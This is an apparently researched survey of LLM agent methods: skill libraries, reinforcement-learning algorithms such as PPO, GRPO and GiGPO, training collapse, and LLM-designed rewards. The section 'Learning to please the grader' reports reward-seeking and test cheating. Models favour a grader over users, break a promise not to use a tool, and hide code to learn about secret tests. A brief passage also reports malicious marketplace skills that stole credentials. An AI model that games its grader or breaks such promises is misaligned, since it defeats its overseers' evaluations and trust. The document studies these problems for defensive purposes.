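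Curated skills raised the success rate by an average of 16.6 percentage points across 18 combinations of model and agent program. They helped most when a task depended on a procedure that the model didn't come up with on its own. In one task, the agent has to use river data to find places at risk of flooding. The skill names the statistical distribution that the US Geological Survey uses, and success rose from 1.9% to 68.5%. Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter by quality, so a typical public skill would probably help less. Even these skills lowered success on 13 of the 87 tasks, sometimes by steering the agent towards a more elaborate method than the task needed.

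Skills that models extract from real attempts do better than skills written in advance. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) paired models that wrote such skills with models that used them. The skills helped in 75% of the pairings and hurt in 25%. They did worst in ALFWorld, where they hurt in 47% of pairings, but the result depended on which model used the skills. GPT-5.4 gained from the skills written by all five models, while three smaller models did worse on average.

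Checking skills before they enter the library also seems to help. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, finds that libraries with a real test at admission usually outperform those that accept whatever the agent proposes. For example, one system accepts an edit to a skill only if it improves results on separate tasks. The survey adds that more checking isn't always better.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes ASPIRE, an agent that writes and repairs robot programs. Adding a skill library and a system for recording and rerunning programs raised its success rate on a set of simulated manipulation tasks from 14% to 62%. The experiment added both at once, so the library's share of the gain is unknown.

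Reports of very large gains often cover only the tasks for which an agent managed to write a skill. In one example from *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), a self-written skill for spreadsheet formulas raised the success rate from 20% to 100%. The skill named the right software library, listed the formula patterns and added a step to recompute the results. The example shows that a model can write a good skill, but it leaves out the tasks for which the model couldn't write one.

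### Training an agent to use its library

A frozen model may write poor skills or use good ones badly. Training can address both problems if the reward depends on what happens when the agent reuses a skill. *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called SAGE. The paper uses AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps and has 750 tasks in groups of three similar ones.

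The SAGE agent works by writing a function and calling it straight away. If the function runs without an error, it enters the library. During training, the agent attempts two similar tasks in a row, starting with an empty library. If r₁ and r₂ are the ordinary rewards for the two tasks, with 1 for success, the training rewards are

R₁ = r₁ + u × [r₁ = 1] × [r₂ = 1]

R₂ = r₂ + u × [r₂ = 1]

Here u is 1 if the second attempt uses a skill from the first and 0 otherwise, and each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. If both attempts succeed, each earns 2 when the second reuses a skill from the first and 1 when it doesn't. The extra reward encourages the model to write functions in the first attempt that work beyond that task. A version of GRPO updates the weights.

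The table gives results on AppWorld's normal test set for Qwen2.5-32B. A group counts as solved only if the agent completes all three of its tasks.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Groups solved | Steps | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, frozen | 39.2% | 18.6% | not given | not given |
| With a library, frozen | 30.7% | 19.6% | 13.4 | 2,988 |
| With a library, after imitating Claude | 55.2% | 41.7% | 11.4 | 1,340 |
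| SAGE | 72.0% | 60.7% | 12.1 | 1,475 |
| SAGE with its library emptied | 71.4% | 54.8% | 16.0 | 1,937 |
| GRPO without a library | 69.2% | 51.8% | 16.4 | 3,613 |

Without training, the model solved fewer tasks with a skill library than as a plain ReAct agent. After training, SAGE beat GRPO by 8.9 points on whole groups of tasks and generated 59% fewer tokens. Based on a run with the library emptied, stored skills account for 5.9 of the 8.9 points but only about a fifth of the token savings. They made almost no difference on single tasks.

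The method also needed a stronger model to get started. Wang, Yan and colleagues first trained the agent to imitate successful runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they started SAGE from the untrained model, the agent solved only 25.6% of groups. The best starting point without Claude's data led to 55.3%. However, imitation doesn't fully explain SAGE's lead, since SAGE also beat a GRPO agent that had started with imitation.

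*SkillRL* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent with a library of written advice instead of code. A stronger model, OpenAI's o3, turns successful and failed trajectories into short skills, each with a name, a principle and a note on when to apply it. General skills, such as searching places the agent hasn't visited, are always in the context, and the agent also retrieves up to six skills for the type of task. The skills are 10 to 20 times shorter than the original trajectories.

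The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, first learns from o3's demonstrations how to use skills. It then trains with GRPO, and after each validation round, o3 uses failures from task types with low success rates to add or revise skills.

| Agent, Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexion, frozen | 42.7% | 28.8% |
| GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GRPO with SimpleMem, a general memory system | 62.5% | 46.9% |
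| SkillRL | 89.9% | 72.7% |

SkillRL's 12.3-point lead on ALFWorld can't be credited to the library alone, because Xia and colleagues took the GRPO scores from earlier work and gave their own agent demonstrations from o3. The poor result with SimpleMem suggests that stored experience can also hinder training. *Skill-V* (2026), a later method that tests its skills with executable checks, reports 95.3% on ALFWorld and 85.9% on WebShop under the same evaluation protocol.

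### How libraries fail

A program can pass its test and still contain a bug, because a single successful run tests only the branches that ran. One of Voyager's stored skills, `craftWoodenPlanks`, looks for a log in the inventory and mines one if there isn't any. But the printed code never updates the variable that records which kind of log the agent has, so after mining a log, it tries to craft an item with no name. The program works if the agent starts with a log, which is presumably how it passed.

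Voyager's checker can also mistake an earlier success for a new one, because it reads only the final state. One example in its prompt treats rotten flesh in the inventory as proof that the agent killed a zombie, but the flesh could be left over from an earlier fight. A checker that also had the starting inventory could tell the difference. Wang and colleagues mention that the checker sometimes missed real successes too, failing to recognise string as a sign that the agent had killed a spider.

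Even a fairly accurate checker can fill a library with bad skills if most candidates are bad. Li, Luo and colleagues report that the best of thirteen image-based models for judging robot tasks had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77. Suppose a checker is right 77% of the time on both working and faulty programs, and one program in five works. Out of 100 programs, it would accept about 15 of the 20 good ones and 18 of the 80 bad ones, so more than half of the library would be faulty. Failure also becomes more likely when skills call one another. If each program works 95% of the time, a chain of four works about 81% of the time.

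Skills from other people bring a further risk, since their instructions and scripts can contain an attack. Jiang and colleagues describe a campaign that placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills in a public marketplace and stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. An agent should run unfamiliar skills with restricted permissions, even if they seem to work.

An agent has to find the right skill before it can use it, but *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that almost all the evidence for skills comes from tests in which somebody has already picked the right one for the task. SAGE's main results also rely on labels that identify similar tasks. Without the labels, the share of groups solved stayed at 60.1% when the program matched the wording of the new task to earlier tasks, but fell to 56.0% when it searched by embeddings of the skills. Matching the wording may work less well outside AppWorld,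 where similar tasks have very similar instructions.

Listing every skill in the context avoids the search but uses more tokens. In *Learning by Doing* (2026), which describes a commercial skill system, an index of 62 skills added about 2,300 tokens to each model call on AppWorld, and the number of tokens used per solved task rose in seven of nine comparisons. The descriptions can also influence an agent that never opens the skills, as *The Regression Tax* (2026) shows from execution records. Even an agent that finds the right skill can fail by following it too rigidly, a failure that *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) also lists.

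Skills become outdated when the environment changes. Minecraft's recipes stayed the same during the Voyager experiments, but a skill for a website may stop working when somebody moves a button. An outdated program will often stop with an error, but outdated written instructions are harder to check because the agent may improvise around the wrong step and get a wrong result. Jiang and colleagues include monitoring and retiring skills in the skill life cycle, whereas Voyager's loop has no step for removing them. A builder can store a small test with each skill, run it again after every change to the environment, and remove the skill if the test fails.

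A builder can test whether a whole library helps by freezing it and running the agent on new tasks with and without it. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026) found that few studies measure how much of the gain remains on new tasks. Counting fixed and broken tasks separately is also useful, because an average can hide many broken ones. On one set of business tasks in *Learning by Doing*, skills fixed between 73 and 94 tasks per comparison but broke between 14 and 32 that the agent had solved without them. The run without the library should also leave out the skill descriptions, so that the comparison includes any harm they do.

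## Training the model's weights on the reward

ReAct, Reflexion and Voyager improve the agent only by changing the model's input. Reinforcement learning can also change the weights, making actions that led to reward more probable in similar situations. The language model still chooses every action, but the agent no longer needs notes or examples in its context to repeat what worked.

### PPO and the value head

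GLAM, the agent that scores every legal action, is an early direct policy trained this way. Carta and colleagues built BabyAI-Text, a text version of a grid game, in which the agent has six commands, such as "turn left", "go forward" and "pick up". The tasks range from walking to a named object to finding a key and unlocking the door of the same colour. The model is Flan-T5 with 780 million parameters, and its context contains the commands, the goal, the last three observations and the last two actions.

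The training algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which needs an estimate of how much reward the agent can still expect. GLAM gets this from a *value head*, a small network attached to the language model that turns its internal representation of the context into one number. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent plays with its current weights, and the program records the probability of each action it takes.
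2. The algorithm computes each action's *advantage*, which measures how much better things went than the value head predicted.
3. It changes the weights to make actions with positive advantages more probable and actions with negative advantages less probable.
4. It corrects the value head's predictions using the rewards that the agent received.

If V(s) is the value head's estimate for state s, the simplest version of the advantage is

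A = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

Suppose the value estimate is 0.5 before the agent picks up the right key and 0.7 afterwards. There is no immediate reward, so with γ = 1 the advantage is 0.2. Training makes picking up the key more probable even if the agent then walks past the door, because the drop in value lowers the advantage of the later steps.

One batch of episodes can be misleading, so PPO limits how much each update can change the policy. If ρ is an action's new probability divided by its old one, the algorithm maximises

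min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" keeps ρ within the given range. With ε = 0.2, an action with a probability of 0.30 and a positive advantage earns no further credit once its probability passes 0.36. The agent has to collect new episodes before it can go further. Most of the methods below also subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model.

Over four runs, GLAM succeeded in an average of 80% of episodes after 250,000 steps and 90% after about 600,000. Flan-T5 without its pretrained weights was still below 20% after 1.5 million steps, as was a small network often used for text games. A PPO agent that received the grid as symbols, which are easier to learn from than text, reached almost 40%. The Flan-T5 without pretraining also had a different output layer, because scoring commands by their text failed without pretraining, but the gap is still strong evidence that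 pretraining speeds up learning.

Trial and error also beat imitation on the simplest task, walking to an object. After 400,000 steps of reinforcement learning, GLAM succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 73% for the same model trained to imitate 400,000 steps taken by a program that never fails. One likely reason is that the program never gets lost, so its episodes contain few examples of recovering from a mistake.

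### GRPO and the credit assignment problem

A value function is one more thing to train, and its errors feed into every update. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) does without one. The agent attempts the same task several times from the same starting state, and the average result serves as the baseline. If R is an attempt's total reward, then

A = (R − mean of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

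Suppose the agent makes eight attempts to heat the mug and put it on the coffee table, and two succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

GRPO applies that number to every step of the attempt. If a successful agent opened six empty drawers before it found the mug, all six actions get +1.73. If another agent found the mug, heated it and then ran out of steps on the way to the table, its good actions all get −0.58. These errors average out over many attempts, since useless actions should be more common in failures, but the averaging is slow when episodes are long. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) note in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* that an ALFWorld episode can run to 50 steps and more than 20,000 tokens.

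The formula has two other weaknesses. When all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing. Dividing by the standard deviation inflates the advantages of rare results. A single success in eight gets +2.65, whereas four successes in eight get +1 each. Feng and colleagues tried leaving out the division in their own method, which helped on harder tasks such as WebShop and made little difference elsewhere.

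### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Feng and colleagues' GiGPO keeps GRPO's comparison of whole attempts and adds a comparison of single actions. Agents attempting the same task often pass through the same states, because they start in the same place and tend to return to states they have already visited. After the attempts end, the program groups the actions taken in each state and compares the discounted returns that followed them.

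Their illustration uses a page of search results in WebShop. In one attempt, the agent clicks the wrong item, goes back, clicks the right one and buys it. In another, it clicks "next page" and never finds the product. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a reward of 1 for the purchase, the three clicks on the results page compare as follows.

| Click on the results page | Discounted return | Return minus the mean |
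|---|---|---|
| Wrong item | 0.95³ ≈ 0.857 | +0.255 |
| Right item | 0.95 | +0.348 |
| Next page | 0 | −0.602 |

The order is correct, but the wrong item still gets a positive score, because the agent recovered from the mistake. Only the discount separates it from the right item, and with γ = 1 the two would tie. GiGPO then adds this step advantage to the advantage of the whole attempt:

A = A(attempt) + ω × A(step)

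Feng and colleagues set ω to 1. Both item clicks belong to the same successful attempt, so the final difference between them is still only about 0.09. The comparison separates both clicks much more clearly from "next page".

GiGPO needs no additional episodes, and its extra calculations took about half a second of a six-minute update. More than 65% of the states in ALFWorld training came up more than once, so the method could often compare actions taken from the same state. If no state recurs, the step advantage is zero and the method is equivalent to GRPO. Success fell when Feng and colleagues removed either the step advantage or the attempt advantage.

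Two visits can look the same and still differ in what the agent has already done. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ALFWorld in which the agent stands at the same countertop twice with empty hands. On one visit, it has already found and moved one of the objects. This makes success more likely whatever it does next, so its next action gets credit for the earlier work.

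Comparing only steps with matching histories avoids this but leaves many steps without a signal. In *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Fan and Liu (2026) found that this happened to 33.7% of steps in WebShop and 44.5% in ALFWorld, either because they had no counterpart or because all their counterparts ended the same way.

Their method, ProGPO, fills the gap by estimating the value of a state from the attempts that passed through it. An action's credit is the change in value it causes. Suppose two of eight attempts at the mug task succeed, so the starting state has a value of 0.25 (ignoring the discount). Four attempts begin by opening the right cabinet, and both successes are among them, so the state with the cabinet open has a value of 0.5. Opening the cabinet therefore earns +0.25 in all four attempts, including the two that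 later fail, where GRPO would give it −0.58. ProGPO's credit is the same idea as PPO's advantage, with averages in place of a trained value head. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ProGPO reached success rates of 90.1% on ALFWorld and 71.5% on WebShop, compared with 87.8% and 67.6% for the best earlier method that Fan and Liu ran themselves.

*Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) joins all the attempts at a task into a single graph, with states as points and actions as the links between them. Its method, G2PO, also credits each action with the change in value, but it compares that change with the changes from all the other actions in the graph. A breakthrough therefore gets more credit than a slightly better choice at an unimportant moment, a difference that comparing actions within one state can't capture.

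MCGPO, Zhang and colleagues' own method, matches steps by both the state and the progress made so far, such as which parts of the task are complete. It then uses half of the attempts to form pairs of different actions and the other half to estimate which action did better. Because there is little evidence for each pair, MCGPO gives most pairs a low weight. In 78% of the pairs on WebShop, the less common action had only a single attempt behind it.

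### Prompting and training on the same model

A table in Zhang and colleagues' October 2026 paper compares prompting and training on the same base models. The figures below are success rates on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. MCGPO builds on GraphGPO.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 4.1% | 5.2% | 14.8% | 7.8% |
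| ReAct | 12.8% | 11.3% | 31.2% | 19.5% |
| Reflexion | 21.8% | 21.9% | 42.7% | 28.8% |
| PPO | 54.4% | 51.5% | 80.4% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| GraphGPO | 92.6% | 77.0% | 94.8% | 80.7% |
| MCGPO | 93.7% | 78.1% | 96.3% | 81.2% |

For models this small, the choice between prompting and training matters far more than the choice of prompt. On the 7B model, even GRPO, the lowest-scoring training method shown here, beats Reflexion by 35 points on ALFWorld and 37 on WebShop. The trained 1.5B models also beat the prompted 7B model. But the trained agents had far more practice than the prompted agents. Each of Zhang and colleagues' runs has 250 updates with 16 tasks and eight attempts per task, which makes 32,000 attempts at the types of task used in the test.

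Only the last two rows are new measurements. Zhang and colleagues copied the others from earlier papers, and the prompting rows originally came from Feng and colleagues' 2025 experiments. The SkillRL comparison contains the same scores for Reflexion and GRPO, so the agreement between these papers isn't independent confirmation.

The results in the table don't show which of the best methods is better. On WebShop with the 7B model, MCGPO leads GraphGPO by half a point, but MCGPO's three runs have a standard deviation of five points. MCGPO's training on WebShop also uses details from the shop's scoring program, such as which of the requested attributes a product matches. The older methods in the table didn't have this information. MCGPO's gains on WebShop were clearer with newer models. Success rose from 78.2% to 82.1% with Qwen3-4B and from 79.7% to 84.8% with Qwen3-8B, and MCGPO scored higher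 in all six pairs of runs. ALFWorld leaves little room for improvement, since Wang, Song and colleagues report 96.9% for G2PO with the 7B model.

The ranking of PPO and GRPO also varies. GRPO is 18 points ahead on ALFWorld with the smaller model, but PPO is slightly ahead with the larger one.

The differences between training methods were smaller in a more difficult environment, AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps. Wang, Song and colleagues also tested the methods there, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. ReAct solved 10.5% of tasks, PPO 19.1%, GRPO 24.8%, GiGPO 25.7% and G2PO 27.6%. GRPO, GiGPO and G2PO each more than doubled ReAct's result, but G2PO led GRPO by only about three percentage points, compared with 19 on ALFWorld.

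Zhang and colleagues' table also includes two large prompted models. GPT-4o scored 48.0% on ALFWorld and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.3%, but both models are old. Wang, Song and colleagues tested newer ones in June 2026. Qwen3.5-397B succeeded on 71.9% of ALFWorld tasks and 17.2% of WebShop tasks, and DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded on 53.1% and 18.0%. A trained model with 7 billion parameters beat a prompted one with 397 billion on both benchmarks.

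These figures may understate what large frozen models can do. Qwen3.5-397B completed 96.6% of the tasks that involve moving one object and 70.4% of the cooling tasks, but none of the heating tasks. Heating takes almost the same steps as cooling, so the model probably misinterpreted the command, and an extra line in the prompt might fix this. It also scored lower on WebShop than ReAct did with a model about one-fiftieth its size, which again suggests a problem with the interface. Neither paper tests the strongest commercial models of late 2026.

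### Transfer to new tasks

ALFWorld's test games take place in new rooms, but the task types are the same as in training. A high score therefore shows that the agent can do these tasks in unfamiliar rooms, but not whether its training helps with other types of task.

Carta and colleagues tested GLAM on several kinds of change. Replacing object names with nouns absent from training, such as "tree", had no effect, but invented names such as "faze dax" lowered its success rate by 13%. The agent had evidently learned how the text describes positions and distances, and could apply this to any object.

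GLAM did much worse when the commands changed. With synonyms such as "move ahead" for "go forward", its success rate fell by 87%, to 12%. The untrained model managed 1%, so some of the learning carried over, but the agent had mostly learned to use particular words. When Carta and colleagues translated the task of walking to an object into French, GLAM succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 30% for random actions, even though Flan-T5 can translate simple French sentences.

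New combinations of familiar tasks were also hard. GLAM was trained to pick up one object, and to pick up one object and then go to another. When asked to pick up two objects in order, it succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 7% before training and 5% for random actions. The test was difficult because GLAM hadn't fully learned the two-part tasks in training.

Dilkes and colleagues tested whether what a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned in one game transferred to another. They trained it with a version of GRPO on either Snake, in which the agent collects apples and avoids collisions, or Frozen Lake, in which it crosses a grid without falling into a hole. Both games use the same four moves.

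| Trained on | Tested on | Average reward before | Average reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snake | Snake | −2.61 | −1.49 |
| Snake | Frozen Lake | −0.21 | 0.05 |
| Snake | Frozen Lake, slippery ice | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Frozen Lake | Frozen Lake | −0.16 | 0.57 |
| Frozen Lake | Frozen Lake, slippery ice | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Frozen Lake | Snake | −2.70 | −2.67 |

Training on Snake helped a little on Frozen Lake, but training on Frozen Lake did not help on Snake. Part of the gain may come from learning to write moves in the correct format rather than from better planning. Frozen Lake gives a reward of 0 or 1, so the negative score at the start must come from the penalty of 0.5 for each invalid action. An agent that learned only the correct format would improve on both games.

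Training can also make an agent ignore its instructions. In one version of Snake, the apples are poisoned, and the prompt explains that eating one loses a point. The best agent trained on ordinary Snake did much worse in this version than the model before training, because it kept going for the apples. The average over all eight runs also fell, from −3.30 to −3.51, but the runs varied too much for this difference to mean much.

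For a single narrow task, a language model may be the wrong policy to train. A deep Q-network (a neural network that learns to estimate the value of each move) averaged 4.58 after training only on Snake, while the best of Dilkes and colleagues' language models scored 0.45. On Frozen Lake, however, their model outscored an untrained 72-billion-parameter model after training. The untrained model scored 0.38.

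### When training collapses

Training on long interactions often goes well for a while and then fails. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models on WebShop and three simple games: a choice between two slot machines, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Frozen Lake. The agents improved early on in the slot-machine game and Sokoban, then collapsed. On WebShop, they improved without collapsing. This may be because the model already succeeded fairly often at the start, but it was also larger, with 3 billion parameters instead of 0.5 billion.

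In the slot-machine game, the agents' early reasoning contained varied ideas about what the machines' names might mean and which would pay more. Later, almost every response used the same phrases and reached the same decision. Wang, Wang and colleagues call this an "Echo Trap". A phrase that happens to precede a reward becomes more probable, so it appears in more of the agent's own attempts, which are the only data it learns from.

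Several warning signs appeared before the reward fell. When the agent learned Frozen Lake with PPO, the spread of rewards among attempts at the same task dropped sharply at update 40, but the average reward didn't fall until about update 90. A drop in spread isn't always bad, since it also happens when the agent has learned to succeed every time, but either way the agent has little left to learn from those tasks. Sudden jumps in the size of the weight updates came later, and the agent rarely recovered after them.

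PPO was more stable than GRPO in Sokoban and the slot-machine game, collapsing later and reaching higher scores. GRPO was more stable in Frozen Lake, where the agent slips on the ice at random, so the outcome is hard for a value function to predict.

Wang, Wang and colleagues delayed or prevented the collapse by training only on the tasks where the results varied most between attempts. When they kept three quarters of the tasks, PPO stayed stable in Frozen Lake for 140 updates instead of 100. With half of them, it didn't collapse at all. The filtering helped GRPO less.

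They also found that rewarding only success does little to produce good reasoning. Agents told to think before acting often went back to choosing actions directly when the thoughts brought no extra reward, and some wrote thoughts that didn't match the state of the game. A builder who trains a ReAct agent on outcomes therefore can't assume that its thoughts will stay accurate.

Variety in the reasoning can hide a different failure. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe agents whose reasoning still varies from one attempt to the next but no longer depends on the situation. They call this *template collapse*. If X is the context and Z is the reasoning, the total variety of the reasoning splits into two parts:

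H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z | X) is the *entropy* of the reasoning Z in a given context X, or how much the reasoning varies when the agent faces the same situation again. I(X; Z) is the *mutual information*, or how much you can tell about the situation from the reasoning. Researchers usually monitor something like H(Z | X), which can stay high while I(X; Z) falls to zero. For example, an agent might have twenty ways of writing that it should look around carefully and take the best next step, and use each equally often in every room.

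Wang, Gui and colleagues test for this by taking a piece of reasoning from one of, say, 64 contexts, computing the probability the model assigns it in each, and checking whether the true context ranks first. If the reasoning has become a template, the true context ranks first only about 1.6% of the time, the rate expected by chance. Measures of this kind had a modest correlation with final performance, of up to 0.39, whereas the correlation for entropy, the usual measure, was slightly negative.

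Their explanation starts from the fact that training pursues several aims at once:

objective = advantage − λ₁ × (distance from the original model) + λ₂ × entropy

The last two terms keep the model fluent and varied, and they have about the same strength for every task. The strength of the first, the advantage term, depends on how much the results differ between attempts. If all eight attempts at a task succeed, or all eight fail, the advantage is zero and only the other two terms act on the weights, pushing the model towards fluent, varied text whether or not it suits the situation. When Wang, Gui and colleagues sorted tasks by the variance of their rewards, the update from the advantage term grew with the variance, while the update from the other terms stayed about the same.

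They also address the problem by filtering tasks. If four tasks have 0, 1, 4 and 8 successes in eight attempts each, their reward variances are 0, 0.125, 0.286 and 0. The filter ranks the tasks by variance and keeps the top ones until they make up a chosen share of the total variance. With a share of 90%, it keeps the two tasks with mixed results. Filtering strengthened the link between context and reasoning and raised the success rate in planning, mathematics, web navigation and programming. But it can't teach the agent a task that the agent never solves. For that, the agent needs an easier version of the task, a demonstration or a more informative reward.

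Even without a collapse, results can vary a lot between runs. In Dilkes and colleagues' Snake experiment, the final reward across eight runs with the same settings averaged −1.49, with a standard deviation of 1.09 and a best of 0.45. The researchers suspect that some runs, by chance, never explored a good strategy. A builder should therefore expect to train several times and be cautious about a paper that reports only one run.

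### Learning to please the grader

AI laboratories also train their own models with reinforcement learning on agent tasks, especially in programming, where a program can grade the result. An agent can raise its reward by doing what its developers want or by working out what the grader checks. An observer cannot distinguish the two from the agent's behaviour as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour.

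*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to test whether a model puts the grader ahead of the users. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, make two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents report that the grader prefers one style of code and that users prefer another, while the other copy's documents swap these preferences. Neither set describes how a model behaves, so the copies can't simply imitate a described behavior. If both copies write code in the style their documents say the grader prefers, the model puts the grader ahead of the users.

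They tested the method on models deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified whom a model had been trained to please, but did less well with the model trained to please users. They then applied it to four stages of the training run behind OpenAI's o3. These versions had no safety training, so they differ from the model OpenAI released.

On average over 14 programming tests, the later versions sided more with the grader when the documents put it in conflict with the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those three instead, the later versions favored each side about as much as the earlier ones had, so they were probably not just better at remembering documents. The increase in siding with the grader was large on two of the four main tests and uncertain on the other two.

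Another experiment used a preference that matters more than code style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these two preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

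| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late model had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so 87% is close to its normal rate. The 9% is more telling, because the model became honest once it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, even though it had read in the same documents that its developers cared more about finishing the task. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

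Training that directly rewards cheating makes this tendency much stronger. Højmark and colleagues compared the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. On one feature of code style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15 points.

Højmark and colleagues collect signs of the same thing in more recent models from developers' reports and outside tests. The evaluation group METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ReAct agent and recorded the highest rate of cheating it had detected in any public model. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out about a task's secret tests. Anthropic examined training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8 in which neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In about 5% of them, a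 monitor that reads the model's internal activations still found signs that the model was taking a grader into account, so reading an agent's written reasoning is not enough to rule this out.

The experiments on o3 don't show how common the behaviour is in a finished product, since developers add safety training and the documents were designed to create a conflict. They show a weakness in testing an agent with the grader that trained it. An agent that has learned to satisfy that grader will pass, whatever it does when nobody is checking. A builder can score some episodes with a second grader that played no part in the training, and read the episodes where the two graders disagree. This catches an agent that has learned the quirks of one grader, but not one that can also work out what the new grader rewards.

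## Using the model to score behaviour for a smaller policy

When a language model only scores behaviour, a much smaller policy network chooses the actions. The network learns whatever behaviour scores highly, so it can learn the wrong behaviour if the scores are wrong.

### Three ways to get a score

Pternea and colleagues credit *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) with the first use of a language model to design an agent's reward. The user specifies an objective with a few examples or a definition. A program describes an episode in text, and GPT-3 answers whether the behaviour fits the objective. The agent receives a reward of 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The method suits objectives that are hard to write as a formula, such as negotiating stubbornly.

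| Task | GPT-3's labels correct | Agent trained on the labels | Agent trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject a split of money | 91% | 90% | 100% |
| Pick a fair or efficient outcome in a two-player game | 61% | 88% | 100% |
| Negotiate over books, hats and balls in a given style | 90% | 80% | 84% |

Labelling accuracy is an imperfect guide to what the agent learns. In the two-player games, GPT-3 could miss one of two correct outcomes and still train a good agent, because the agent needed to find only one. In the negotiation task, when the agent had to avoid repeating a proposal, a small classifier trained on the same three examples matched GPT-3's accuracy closely, but did so by answering "no" 96% of the time. This left its agent with very few rewards to learn from, and the agent did much worse than GPT-3's.

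With AI feedback, the language model only picks the better of two observations or gives no preference, so it doesn't have to use a scale consistently across thousands of separate calls.

**Measuring similarity.** A smaller model can turn the goal description and the observation into embeddings u and v. The reward is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way:

reward = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

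Scoring behaviour by embedding similarity needs no generated text, but it can miss differences in meaning between similarly worded descriptions. In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) trained agents for two opposite goals described with the same words in a different order: to collect gold but not kill monsters, and to kill monsters but not collect gold. The two agents behaved almost identically when their rewards came from an embedding that ignores word order, but when the rewards came from a language model's labels, one collected gold and the other fought monsters.

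### From preferences to a policy

The usual way to turn preferences into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives two observations the scores r(o₁) and r(o₂), the probability that the first is the preferred one is

P(o₁ ≻ o₂) = exp(r(o₁)) ÷ (exp(r(o₁)) + exp(r(o₂)))

For example, scores of 2 and 0.5 give a probability of about 0.82. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12 and 10.5 give the same result.

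Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the language model's choices. It minimises the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all the pairs:

- if the language model preferred o₁, loss = −log P(o₁ ≻ o₂)
- if it preferred o₂, loss = −log P(o₂ ≻ o₁)
- if it had no preference, loss = −½ [log P(o₁ ≻ o₂) + log P(o₂ ≻ o₁)]

With the scores above, the loss is 0.20 if the language model preferred the first observation and 1.70 if it preferred the second. For a tie, the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. Klissarov and colleagues print this formula without the minus sign and with one logarithm missing, so minimising their version would train the reward model to give the preferred observation the lower score.

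The correct version appears in Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, an earlier paper with the same lead author. Motif is a method for NetHack, a game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon, fights monsters and collects items. The game shows a short message on 10% to 20% of screens, such as "The door opens." Motif uses these messages in three phases:

1. Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, compares 500,000 pairs of messages from saved games. The prompt asks it to prefer signs of a higher score, such as killing monsters, finding gold or going downstairs.
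2. A small neural network learns from these preferences to score any message.
3. A policy network plays the game and learns with PPO. After each action, the small network scores the new message, and that score serves as the reward, alone or added to the game's own.

The language model is used only in the first phase, which takes roughly half a million calls regardless of how long the policy trains. The finished policy plays without calling the language model.

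Before phase 3, Motif sets low raw scores to zero, since small differences are mostly noise, and divides the rest by N^β, where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the episode. With β = 3, a message's second appearance gives an eighth of the reward of its first. Without this division, an agent could keep collecting reward by opening and closing the same door.

### What Motif learned in NetHack

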